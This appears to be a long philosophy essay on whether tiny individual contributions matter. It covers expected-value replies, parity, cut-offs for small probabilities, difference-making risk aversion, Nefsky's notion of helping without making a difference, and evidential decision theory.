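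Suppose that one drop of water never makes a difference to a thirsty traveller's suffering. Imagine 10,000 travellers on a staircase with 10,000 steps, one on each step. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the canteen on step 2 holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveller on step 1 moves to the top and everyone else moves down one step. She gains almost a pint, and each of the others loses one drop, which by the supposition does not increase their suffering. Total suffering should therefore fall. But there is still one traveller on every step, with the same canteens as before. If the travellers are all alike, swapping their places cannot have reduced the total, so one drop must sometimes make a difference.

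In Barnett's second argument, someone shares out 5,000 pints among the travellers in the best possible way. If single drops don't matter, taking one drop from each traveller who has water yields at least half a pint, and giving it to a thirsty traveller improves on the best distribution, which is impossible. Unlike the staircase argument, this one assumes, as Barnett concedes, that there is a best distribution. Someone who thinks suffering is inherently imprecise might deny that.

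*The Significance of Tiny Contributions* (Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson, 2021) strengthens the staircase argument. Suppose one drop makes no difference but two do, and that Alice, Bob and Carla have three, two and one drops. Giving Carla three, Alice two and Bob one should reduce suffering, because Carla gains two drops and the others lose only one each. Moving Bob to the top in the same way should reduce it again, and so should moving Alice after that. Everyone then has the amount they started with, yet total suffering has supposedly fallen three times.

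A defender of harmless drops could reply that a group can suffer more even if no member does. Carlson and colleagues note that a committee can perhaps become more confused when one member grows surer of a view the others reject, although no individual is more confused. They answer the reply with a case in which two people, Dee and Ed, have 500 drops each, and 100 drops is the smallest amount that affects anyone.

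- First, Dee gets 100 more drops and Ed loses 99. Dee suffers less and Ed suffers no more, so their combined suffering falls.
- Then Ed gets 100 more drops and Dee loses 99. Their combined suffering falls again.

Both now have 501 drops, so one extra drop each has reduced their combined suffering, although a single drop was supposed to be far too little to matter. The same argument works with slightly different numbers if the smallest effective amount is vague.

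Barnett concludes that the travellers will suffer more if someone keeps her pint. Carlson and colleagues rightly say that this conclusion is too strong. The argument shows only that there is at least one threshold between no water and a full pint, and a particular contribution might not cross it.

But the expected-value reply holds even if some pints make no difference. Suppose each man feels relief only at every hundredth drop, and these points differ from man to man. One pint gives each of the 10,000 men a drop, which takes about 100 of them past a threshold, and each of those men gets the relief of 100 drops. If the men all had the same thresholds and the total amount of water were uncertain, the pint would have a 1-in-100 chance of giving all 10,000 that relief. In both cases, the expected relief equals 100 drops' worth for each of 100 men.

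### Outcomes on a par

Hedden argues that a series of outcomes cannot get worse overall if each is exactly as good as the one before. But this leaves open the possibility that each is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the one before. Philosophers call such outcomes *on a par*.

A philosophy job may be neither better nor worse than a journalism job without the two being exactly equal. If they were equal, adding $100 to the philosopher's salary would make the philosophy job better, and often it doesn't. This relation, called parity, can arise when value depends on several factors and there is no precise way to trade one off against another.

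The original machine varies only the intensity of one kind of pain, so Hedden thinks its settings are never on a par. He describes another machine that alternates between throbbing and burning pain as the intensity rises. Each setting is on a par with the next, because a slightly stronger pain of a different kind is neither better nor worse nor exactly as bad. No single switch makes the outcome worse, yet all the switches together take the victim from almost no pain to agony. If parity exists, then Kagan's claim that every collective case is a triggering case is false.

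Whether a consequentialist can still condemn a torturer depends on how people should choose between uncertain outcomes that may be on a par. Miriam Schoenfield's principle says that neither of two options is required if a person is certain that neither will bring about greater value. That permits turning on the switch. Hedden considers a rival rule called Prospectism, which works as follows:

1. Take every way of assigning numbers to the outcomes that respects the definite comparisons, so that a better outcome always gets a higher number. Outcomes on a par can go in either order.
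2. For each assignment, calculate the expected value of every option.
3. An act is permissible only if, on at least one assignment, no alternative has a higher expected value.

Suppose there are *n* torturers, and one of them thinks that the number of others who turn on their switches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *n* − 1. As with any such even forecast, her expected difference is then the average step between neighbouring outcomes, whatever numbers the outcomes have. If *O*₀ is the outcome with every switch off and *O*ₙ the one with all of them on, turning on her switch changes the expected value by

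(1/*n*) × [*V*(*O*ₙ) − *V*(*O*₀)].

This is negative on every assignment, because agony is definitely worse than almost no pain. So even though no step is worse than the one before it, prospectism forbids turning on the switch, and the expected harm under each assignment is the proportional value.

If she knew exactly how many others would act, Prospectism would permit her to turn on a switch. For forecasts in between, Hedden says the answer depends on the forecast and on how much parity there is. In a simple model, two outcomes are on a par if they differ by at most *w* switches, and otherwise the one with fewer switches on is better. If the forecast is a bell curve well away from both ends of the range, Prospectism forbids turning on a switch as long as *w* is less than about 2.35 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 500 switches, it forbids this even if *w* is 1,100. If only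 neighbouring settings are on a par, a standard deviation of one switch is enough for Prospectism to forbid it.

The condition about uncertainty is therefore easier to meet than the uniform forecast makes it seem. The rule itself is more controversial. Hedden acknowledges that forbidding an act is counterintuitive when the person knows it will not lead to a worse outcome. He claims only that consequentialists can condemn such acts if Prospectism, or at least its requirement for permissibility, is correct.

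### Emissions, pollution and public opinion

An action can make an expected difference even if no harm can be traced to it afterwards. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in a passage that Barnett quotes, argues that driving on one particular Sunday harms nobody, because no storm, flood, drought or heat wave can be traced to it. But if higher emissions cause more deaths or destroy more homes, some increases in emissions must add to those totals, and a driver has little idea which ones.

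Parity complicates the climate case. Hedden points out that a small increase in emissions may make some people more comfortable and others less so, and may change who is born. There may be no exact way to weigh these effects, so the outcomes with and without the extra emissions could be on a par. Under Prospectism, the driver still has a reason to cut emissions if her uncertainty about the total is wide compared with the range over which outcomes are on a par. Under Schoenfield's principle, she has no such reason if she is certain that her emissions will not make the outcome worse.

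The expected-value reply applies more easily to poisonous air pollution than to smoke that only darkens the sky. People tolerate different amounts of poison, so extra smoke spread over a large population is likely to make someone ill, even if it does nothing to most people. When smoke only darkens the sky, the harm lies entirely in how the sky looks. A critic who thinks that only noticeable differences matter can say that one factory's smoke does no harm, but then faces a version of the staircase argument in which people swap slightly different views of the sky.

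Public opinion often matters because it influences a decision, such as whether a parliament passes a law. The law either passes or fails, even though "widespread support" has no exact boundary. As with the blurred threshold in the appeal, one more supporter can slightly raise the chance that it passes. The expected difference again depends on how close the decision is likely to be. Nefsky's objection applies more directly when the outcome itself is vague, such as a society becoming tolerant. One person's change of mind will not make an intolerant society tolerant, but it may change how that person treats a neighbour.

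## Whether very small chances should count in full

In the expected-value reply, a small chance multiplied by a large stake gives a reason to act. Hedden, answering Budolfson, makes explicit the assumption that an act's chance of making a difference counts no matter how small it is. Someone who gives very small chances less than full weight will reject this even if she accepts every estimate in the calculation. A New Mexico voter in 2008 could agree that she had a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a $30 billion outcome, yet deny that this gave her a $3,000 reason to vote.

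### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

The main argument for her view comes from examples in which the stakes have no limit. Philosophers call a decision theory *fanatical* if it ranks a chance of a large enough prize above a guaranteed good, however small the chance and however valuable the good. Expected value theory is fanatical unless the value of an outcome has an upper limit.

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him with a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man is telling the truth at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The promise still has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal should apparently hand over the wallet. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger can promise more days.

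Pascal could avoid this by setting the chance at exactly zero, but on the standard Bayesian account of learning, no evidence could then raise it, and he ought to become less sceptical if the mugger starts working miracles in front of him. The problem also arises in trivial decisions without a mugger. Someone who maximises expected value without limit would have to ask which option is least likely to contribute to human extinction, and let the answer override everything else.

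Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that very small probabilities should be treated as zero, whatever is at stake. He draws on the mugging and on an older puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss *n* is 1 in 2ⁿ, and the prize is then $2ⁿ, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value. The total is infinite, and someone who maximised expected winnings would pay everything she owned to play, although half of all games pay $2. Monton argues that such people will very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. His own cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which makes the game worth about $50 and means that Pascal need not hand over his wallet.

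In the mugging, nothing connects the size of the promise to the chance that the mugger keeps it, so he can make the expected value as large as he likes. In elections, the stakes and the chance are connected. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan 2007) finds that for voters who care about other people, the expected value of a vote hardly depends on the size of the electorate. The expected difference from a purchase or a vote stays at something like one chicken or a few hundred dollars, which a person can weigh against her other reasons. She can therefore consistently find fanaticism absurd and still accept the reply for votes and purchases, but a cut-off based on probability alone may rule out the reply too.

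### Where to put the cut-off

*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) reviews proposed cut-offs for ignoring small chances. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton lets people choose their own cut-off within reason.

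The choice of cut-off matters a great deal for the expected-value reply. Under Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off, no vote in a recent American presidential election would count, since even the highest estimates of a vote's chance of deciding the outcome are about 1 in a million. The In-N-Out customer's 1-in-4,104 chance of affecting a steer would still count. Monton's cut-off is far below even an Oklahoma voter's 1-in-30-billion chance in 2016.

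High cut-offs also conflict with ordinary caution. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to identify any view that undermines the case for protecting the long-term future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. The chance that a seatbelt will save someone's life on one short drive is far below 1 in 100,000. Under Buffon's rule, Norcross's airline passengers would have no grounds to complain about missing oxygen masks.

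The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discounting, describes a sequence of trades that raises another difficulty. Someone starts with a guaranteed prize, and each trade offers her a vastly larger prize at a slightly lower probability. Suppose each trade makes the prize a thousand times larger and lowers its probability by 1% of what it was. If she accepts every trade, she becomes a fanatic. If she instead ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, she has to refuse the 1,146th trade, which would lower her chance from about 1.005 in 100,000 to 0.995 in 100,000. No prize could compensate her for that small loss of probability, though she accepted much larger losses earlier.

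Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues for a cut-off on different grounds, that we rarely have enough evidence to know how small a very small probability is. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 1 in 10 quadrillion in the mugging. It is a weaker reason to distrust a swing-state voter's 1 in 10 million, which is based on polls and their past errors. The size of an estimate is only a rough guide to its reliability, which depends on the evidence behind it.

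### A test with a million contributions

Ignoring chances below some cut-off causes the most trouble when many people do it at once. Suppose a million people can contribute to a project that would save ten million lives, and each contribution adds one in a million to the chance of success. If everyone contributes, success is certain. Each contribution takes an afternoon and saves ten lives in expectation. But a contributor who ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000 of making a difference will count only the lost afternoon and stay at home. If all million reason this way, nobody contributes, the project fails, and the ten million lives are lost.

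In Kosonen's version, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. If the chances are independent and each is one in a million, a million attempts have about a 63% chance of success, and three million have about 95%. Parfit calls this kind of conflict an *Each-We Dilemma*, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but together they do worse by the same standards.

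The test also bears on the argument by Isaacs and colleagues that if a million extra purchases add 760,000 chickens to production, each purchase must add 0.76 chickens on average. Suppose production rises in jumps of 760,000, one for every million purchases. A shopper who cannot predict the total has about a 1-in-a-million chance of triggering a jump. If she ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, she would put her effect at zero. Every other shopper using that cut-off would do the same, although the million purchases still add 760,000 birds. The averages therefore support the expected-value reply only if small chances count in full.

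Monton's cut-off is low enough to avoid most such cases, since the project would need more than two quadrillion contributors, about 250,000 for every person alive. But Kosonen estimates that a $10,000 donation to asteroid detection would lower the chance of human extinction in the next century by about 1 in 33 quadrillion, which is below Monton's cut-off. The whole search would cost at most $1.2 billion, or 120,000 such donations, and would lower the chance by about 1 in 300 billion, which is far above the cut-off. If each donor applied the cut-off to her own gift, nobody would fund the search, even if it was well worth $1.2 billion.

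### A small chance of what?

The test assumes that contributors apply the cut-off to the chance that they make the difference. They could instead apply it to the chances that the project succeeds or fails. If someone expects 400,000 others to contribute to the project, it has a 40% chance of success without her and a 40.0001% chance with her. Neither success nor failure is improbable, so she has no reason to ignore either, and her contribution keeps its full value of ten lives. For the same reason, a voter could ignore all improbable outcomes and still value her vote in full, as long as both candidates have a reasonable chance of winning.

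Even this version can fail the test if everyone is pessimistic. A contributor who expects fewer than about ten others to join will think success has less than a 1-in-100,000 chance even with her help, so she will ignore that chance. If everyone expects the same, nobody contributes.

Whether a chance is small enough to ignore also depends on how finely outcomes are described. An asteroid strike this century may be likely enough to count when a strike between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is not, and someone could ignore every outcome by describing them all in that much detail. Kosonen prefers a version that ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, since more detailed descriptions do not change the ranking. She argues that human extinction is probably not at either extreme, because better and worse futures are both reasonably likely. Someone using this version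 could still refuse the mugger, whose promise would be at the far end of the ranking.

Applying the cut-off to the difference one makes oneself is harder to defend. Kosonen illustrates this by comparing two space programmes, using a deliberately high cut-off of just over 2%. If neither programme goes ahead, humanity will last one billion years.

| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
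|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is at least as good in every event and better in event B. But if we compare each programme with doing nothing and group events by the size of the gain, a gain of four billion years has only a 2% chance under Programme 1 and a 1% chance under Programme 2. Both chances are below the cut-off, so we ignore them. The remaining possibilities average about 1.03 billion years for Programme 1 and 1.04 billion for Programme 2, so we choose Programme 2, even though it is worse. A defender of the cut-off could group the events differently, but would need a reason other than that it gives the right answer here.

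### Applying the cut-off to groups

Kosonen reports that two defenders of cut-offs, Monton and Nicholas Smith, say that someone who faces similar choices repeatedly should evaluate them together. On this view, a driver should consider a lifetime of wearing a seatbelt, which has a fair chance of preventing a serious injury, rather than ignore the benefit on each trip.

Kosonen extends the idea to different people. Contributors could lower the cut-off until the dilemma disappears, or they could add up the whole group's chances and count each member's small chance if the total is above the cut-off. All million contributors would then join the project. This still doesn't commit them to paying the mugger. If a million people face him, their chances of a reward don't add up, because they all depend on whether he has magical powers, so the chance that anyone gets a reward stays tiny.

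This answer handles both examples well, but it makes what a person ought to do depend on how many other people face similar choices, including people far away whom she cannot affect. Applying it also requires deciding who belongs to the group, whether its members have to be willing to contribute, and how similar their choices must be. If the group leaves out future generations, the same dilemma can arise between them and people alive now.

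A reader commenting on the forum post *Summary: Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* raises a more basic objection. A utilitarian compares the options open to her, and what a million people could achieve together is not one of those options unless she can influence the others. She would need another reason to care about the group's chance. Rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them, might supply one. So might evidential decision theory, which treats her choice as evidence of what similar people will choose.

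The objection is serious for defenders of cut-offs, because they must appeal to the group's chance to avoid the dilemma. Someone who maximises expected value can justify contributing to the million-person project without mentioning the group. Kosonen therefore argues that a cut-off does not undermine the case for contributing to the protection of the long-term future. If defenders of a cut-off consider the group, they must count members' small chances again, and if they don't, their rule leads to avoidable disasters.

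Kosonen's argument also requires the group's chance of making a difference to exceed the cut-off, and whether it does depends on where the cut-off is. In one of her examples, on AI safety, she assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century and supposes that $1 billion would reduce that chance by a hundredth. A $10,000 donation then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, and the full billion lowers it by 1 in 100,000. The full reduction is just above Condorcet's cut-off but only a tenth of Buffon's. Kosonen describes both assumptions as conservative, and a larger budget would increase the reduction, but someone who accepts Buffon's cut-off could reasonably reject her conclusion for $1 billion.

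### The risk of making no difference

People also turn down long shots because they dislike the thought that their own effort will probably achieve nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues call this difference-making risk aversion in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022). In one of their examples, Evie has $1,000 to give away. She believes that giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction has the higher expected value, but that gift would have perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of making a difference, so she prefers a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good.

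Ordinary risk aversion about the outcome would not clearly support Evie's choice, though she might appeal to it. A person who is risk-averse about money prefers a certain $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. Someone who is risk-averse in the same way about how well the world goes dislikes the chance of catastrophe, which may give her more reason to pay to reduce it. Greaves and colleagues say that this kind of risk aversion can favor either paying or not paying. Evie instead wants to avoid the risk of wasting her own $1,000.

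In the million-person project, the two attitudes lead to opposite choices. Suppose each contributor could instead spend the afternoon on something certain to save one life. A person who strongly dislikes making no difference would choose that over saving ten lives in expectation. If all million people chose this way, they would save one million lives, although they were certain to save ten million if they all joined the project.

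Greaves and colleagues prove a similar point with a smaller case. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe and a risky way of helping. The safe option saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life (Greaves and colleagues leave the exact amount open). The risky option has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, but Rio's and Renzo's risky options are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed.

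| Choices | Lives saved, less harm done |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 3 |
| Both risky | 4 |
| One safe, one risky | 1.5 or 5.5, with equal chances |

The risky option has the higher expected value, at two lives against one and a half for the safe option. But if Rio and Renzo are both averse enough to saving nobody themselves, they will both choose the safe option, and the result is certain to be worse than if they had both taken the risk. It is worse for the people in need, though not in every respect by Rio's and Renzo's own preferences, because whichever of them would have saved nobody is glad to have played safe.

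This cannot happen to people who share the same probabilities and maximise the same expected value. If everyone else does their part in the plan with the highest expected value, nobody can improve on it by doing something else. Such people can still fail for other reasons, such as false beliefs about what the others will do. Greaves and colleagues admit that two people with different degrees of ordinary risk aversion can also end up with a result that is certainly worse, so a bad joint result does not always mean somebody cares too much about their personal impact.

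Their other argument needs only one person. A fair coin decides how good the world will be, and an agent has three options:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 |

Option A gives equal chances of 10 and 20, while B gives equal chances of 10 and 25, so anyone who cares only about how good the world will be should choose B. But compared with doing nothing, A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B makes a difference of either 0 or 25. If the value an agent places on her impact rises with its square root, A is worth about 3.2 to her (√10) and B is worth 2.5 (half of √25). She therefore prefers A because it guarantees an improvement, even though B is the better prospect for the world.

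The same thing can happen when people dislike uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Two people each choose an urn, one betting on red and the other on black. A winning bet on the known urn saves ten lives, and one on the unknown urn saves slightly more. Someone who wants reliable odds of saving lives herself may choose the known urn. But if both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them will win, so together they are certain to save more lives than if both had chosen the known urn.

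People might defend these preferences as a wish to lead a meaningful life. A donor who helps save hundreds of children can look back on something she achieved, whereas a donor who helps fund a long shot will probably feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. Monton argues on similar grounds that it isn't rational for an altruist to maximise expected value in such cases. Greaves and colleagues reply that if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, it is odd to seek it through choices that benevolence would reject, though they do not say that wanting a meaningful life is wrong. Their reply seems right for someone whose aim is to help, and people can still care about their own impact for other reasons.

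### Infinitely many contributors

Hedden describes a triggering case in which counting small chances in full would not help, because each person's chance is exactly zero. Infinitely many people, as many as there are whole numbers, each have a switch. Everyone spends eternity in heaven if only finitely many people flip their switches, but goes to hell if infinitely many do. The outcome has a threshold, but nobody can be pivotal, because one more flip cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. Maximizing expected value would therefore permit each person to flip, even though everyone goes to hell if they all do.

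A related case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), which Hedden mentions, is more troubling. Infinitely many people each have a slice of apple they would enjoy eating, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them eat. Whatever the others do, each person makes the outcome slightly better by eating, so a consequentialist would have to require each person to eat. There is also no best plan for the group, because if only finitely many people eat, it would always be better for one more to eat.

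These cases refute the claim that expected value solves every triggering case, but they have little bearing on elections or markets, because every group of voters, shoppers or donors is finite. In a finite group, however large, the steps from one total to the next add up to the whole change in value, so at least one step must make a difference. Hedden thinks we have no firm judgement that flipping would be wrong in his case, so a consequentialist can give it up and limit the reply to finite groups.

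## Reasons to contribute when the expected difference is close to zero

Even someone who doesn't discount small chances will sometimes find that her contribution makes a negligible expected difference. This would happen in the appeal to 10,000 people if it needed 8,000 gifts and she expected about 5,000. The outcome would still change if enough people gave, so she may wonder whether she has some other reason to give.

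### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) describes a Clinton supporter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards a win, although she doesn't think it will make a difference. If challenged, she is likely to say instead that she is expressing support or doing her duty as a citizen, but Nefsky thinks her original view was correct.

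She developed the view in a 2017 paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*. As Fanciullo explains in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, it applies to acts that could be part of what causes an outcome. Such an act could help if three things are true at the time:

- The outcome may occur.
- The outcome may fail to occur.
- If it fails, this may be at least partly because there were too few acts of that kind.

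An act that does not meet these conditions is *superfluous*, which means it cannot play a useful part in bringing about the outcome. In Nefsky's example, a driver sees that her parking meter is paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but she adds money anyway. The police later see a time past six on the meter and don't give her a ticket. Her extra money is part of the reason she gets no ticket, but it is superfluous because she would not have got a ticket for an unpaid meter without it. She could still have got one for parking over the line, but adding money would not have prevented that.

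Pouring a pint in Drops of Water meets all three conditions, because the men may stay thirsty if too few people pour. So does voting in a close election. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams 2024) points out that, on Nefsky's account, if the better candidate has a 50% chance of winning, a vote for her has a 50% chance of helping, even if its chance of deciding the election is 1 in 60 million.

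On this view, the donor whose appeal needs 8,000 gifts has much less reason to give. She can help bring about success only if the appeal succeeds, and under her forecast (a standard deviation of 500) the chance of that is only about 1 in a billion. A gift is most likely to help without making a difference when the total will probably be well above the threshold.

### The vending machine

Other philosophers look for reasons to contribute that don't depend on the contribution being useful, such as fairness, virtue or taking part in a group effort. Nefsky argues that these reasons only seem convincing because we already assume that the contribution could help. She tests this with a case where the contribution clearly couldn't help.

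Three walkers meet two starving hikers near a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One walker has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill and the third has only a quarter. When someone presses the button, the machine drops as many bars as the money inside will buy. The $5 bill buys one bar, the $10 bill buys two, and together they buy three. The quarter buys nothing alone and adds no bars to any of these totals, so it makes no difference whatever the other two walkers do.

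Nefsky thinks that the third walker has no moral reason to put it in, unless further details of the case supply one. If she is right, the usual alternatives run into trouble:

- **Fairness.** A person who lets others do all the work may be treating them unfairly, but a useless quarter is no share of the work. Nefsky also imagines a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old, among a group pushing a car uphill. His pushing neither speeds up the car nor makes the job easier for the others, so it cannot be his fair share.
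- **Virtue and expression.** Keeping a $10 bill while the hikers starve would show a lack of concern for them. Keeping the quarter shows nothing of the kind if its owner knows that it won't help.
- **Participation.** Christopher Kutz holds that people take part in a joint project when they intend to do their part in it, but it is hard to see how adding a useless coin could be anyone's part. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren require only that a person adds to the quantity on which the outcome depends, such as the money in the machine. The third walker can participate in that sense, but Nefsky compares this to asking to hold the granola bars for a moment before the hikers get them.

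She adds that if usefulness doesn't matter, these reasons no longer favour the needed act. In Drops of Water, someone who only wants to match the others' sacrifice could pour her pint on the ground. Someone who wants to express concern could hold up a banner, and someone who wants to participate in Wieland and van Oeveren's sense could add a single drop. The men would stay thirsty if everyone did only these things.

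Nefsky's argument makes it doubtful that such reasons alone can provide the main case for contributing. It does not favour her own view over the expected-value reply, because the quarter in the vending machine example also has an expected difference of zero, and a defender of that reply can agree with everything she says about the example.

### How strong the reason is

Nye and colleagues accept Nefsky's argument about usefulness but think her view doesn't account for how strong our reasons to contribute are. Someone with a free evening needs to compare the strength of these reasons to choose between causes. They propose a proportionality requirement, under which the strength of a reason to contribute is, all else equal, proportional to the contribution's expected benefits. They allow the reason itself to be based on fairness, virtue or helping rather than expected benefits, as long as it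 has more weight when a contribution can be expected to do more good.

Nefsky suggests that a reason to help is stronger when the benefit is greater, when the act's causal role is larger, and when the chance of success is closer to 50%. These factors give the right answer in many comparisons. Suppose a volunteer can work for a candidate for governor who has a commanding lead and plenty of helpers, or for a candidate in a close race for the state legislature. The governor's race matters more, but the volunteer is more useful in the close race, which is roughly why Nefsky's third factor favours it.

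Nye and colleagues describe a case in which her factors diverge from the expected benefits. A worker can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. Three other people will come forward if a childcare bill passes, and otherwise none will. The bill has a 50% chance of passing. The night shift needs four organisers, and the worker has a 50% chance of persuading three others to join her.

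On the day shift, she will be either the only organiser or one more than is needed, so she cannot affect the result. On the night shift, she has a 50% chance of bringing about a union that would not otherwise exist. But whichever shift she joins has a 50% chance of success, and if it succeeds, she will be one of four organisers. According to Nye and colleagues, Nefsky's factors therefore give her no reason to prefer the night shift, although she clearly should.

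The example works even if the worker doesn't recruit the other three. If three people on the night shift have a 50% chance of coming forward whatever she does, her causal role is the same on both shifts, and she can still make a difference only at night. This answers an objection Nefsky could raise, that the worker has a larger causal role on the night shift because she recruits the others.

A better reply uses Nefsky's own point that the two kinds of reason are compatible and both may matter. The worker might have a reason to help on either shift, and a further reason to choose the night shift because she could be pivotal there. This gives the right answer, but only because the chances of success are equal. Suppose the chance of success at night falls to 10%. The day shift then offers a 50% chance of helping and no chance of making a difference, while the night shift offers a 10% chance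 of both. If helping counts for much, the worker should choose the day shift, even though she cannot make a difference there.

Nefsky could avoid this result by accepting the proportionality requirement. Nye and colleagues recommend a version of her view in which how much an act helps depends on its chance of making a difference. A vote would then have a 50% chance of helping to elect the better candidate, but only to a very small degree. They suspect that many people would find this a more compelling reason to vote than a remote chance of casting the deciding ballot. They may be right, but the reason is no stronger than before, since its strength is still close to zero when the expected difference is close to zero.

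In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks likewise holds that a person has a duty to contribute only if she has some prospect of helping and can raise the probability of the outcome to an appropriate extent. The second condition is difficult to meet when her chance of being pivotal is negligible.

### Which acts count as the same kind

The third condition for helping, that the outcome may fail because there are too few acts "of that kind", raises another difficulty. In a 2023 paper that Nye and colleagues discuss at length, Asker asks how to decide what kind of act something is. If putting in a quarter counts as inserting money, it could help after all, because the hikers may go hungry for lack of money. A single drop could also help if it counts as adding water. Nefsky would then face the same objections she raises against others.

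Asker suggests that her best reply is to treat each amount as a separate kind of act and say that larger amounts give stronger reasons. The hikers can't go hungry for lack of quarters when there is only one quarter to put in, so the quarter is superfluous again. But Asker doubts that this reply works for demonstrations or online activism, where contributions don't add to a single measurable quantity.

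Nye and colleagues suggest how Nefsky could extend the reply to such cases. Each person's share would be the probability of a political decision given their act, divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for everyone's acts. If 1,000 activists each leave the probability very slightly above 50%, each has a share of one thousandth. But an act with no effect gets almost the same share, because the probability given that act is still 50%. Nefsky would still need a separate way to exclude superfluous acts.

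Nefsky objects that the expected-value reply makes some reasons too weak and others too strong, and Asker also argues that Nefsky's own view has this problem. For example, Nefsky objects that proportional reasons would condemn an occasional drive to the woods by someone who otherwise emits very little. Her own view may condemn it too, since one fewer drive could help to limit climate change. She can reply that people are not always morally required to do what they have most moral reason to do, but defenders of expected value can give the same reply.

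Fanciullo raises a related problem by replacing the other people in Drops of Water with a single machine. The machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none, and the chance that it releases them equals the chance that enough people would have poured theirs. Adding one more pint seems pointless, yet the men may still stay thirsty for lack of water, so the pint appears to meet Nefsky's conditions. Nefsky could reply that the machine's output doesn't count because it isn't an act. But then she would have to say that a pint is useless if 9,999 separate machines each might add one, even if each machine is as likely to contribute as the person it replaced. Fanciullo finds that implausible.

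The expected-value reply handles these cases more easily. With the single machine, an extra pint is either the first in the cart or the last, so it matters only if the first or last drop affects how a man feels. With 9,999 separate machines, the total could fall at many points in between, as it could with people. The expected difference depends on how the possible totals are spread out, whether people or machines produce them.

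### Choices as evidence

All the calculations so far follow causal decision theory, under which a person should choose the act with the best expected effects. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that gives her the best evidence of good results. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* applies evidential decision theory to contributors who are unlikely to be pivotal. If these contributors are similar, one person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose, even though it doesn't influence them.

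The argument draws on a 1979 paper by David Lewis about two prisoners who decide separately whether to betray each other. Each gets $1,000 for betraying the other, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other stays silent. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal, which pays $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does. Now let *c* be the probability that both make the same choice. Given that a prisoner stays silent, he can expect $1,000,000 × *c*. Given that he betrays, he can expect

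$1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *c*).

Silence has the higher expected payoff if *c* is above 0.5005. The prisoners therefore need to be only slightly more likely to choose alike than differently for evidential decision theory to recommend silence.

In the voting example, Daisy is a much better candidate for president than Donald, and voting takes a couple of hours. A voter lives in New Jersey, where forecasters expect Daisy to get between 56% and 64% of the vote and put her chance of winning the state well above 99%. Under causal decision theory, the voter should probably stay at home. But like-minded people in closer states are deciding whether to vote for similar reasons, so Daisy may be more likely to win the presidency given that this voter turns out than given that the voter stays at home.

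The paper does not put a figure on this effect, but it could be large. Suppose there are a million like-minded people in close states, and each is 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote given that the New Jersey voter does. Her vote is evidence of 1,000 extra votes. In the closest states in 2008, each vote had a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election. At those odds, 1,000 extra votes raise Daisy's chance of winning by about 1 in 10,000, which is worth $3 million if the outcome is worth $30 billion. The extra voters' time, at $40 each, is worth only $40,000.

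A weak correlation is less useful when the threshold is far away. In the appeal that needs 6,500 gifts, suppose the donor expects 5,000 other gifts if she keeps her money and 5,100 if she gives. The chance of success is about 0.14% if she keeps her money and 0.26% if she gives, a gain worth about 1,200 units. But the extra 100 donors pay 50 units each, and someone who cares about everyone equally has to count that total of 5,000. The expected gain would exceed the cost only if her gift were evidence of at least roughly 550 additional gifts.

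A causal decision theorist will object that none of this gives the voter any influence. If the voter stays at home, Daisy does not lose any votes in Pennsylvania as a result. Staying at home gives the voter worse news about what other people are doing, but it does not change what they do. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is correct, and anyone who thinks that reasons to act must come from an act's effects will reject this argument.

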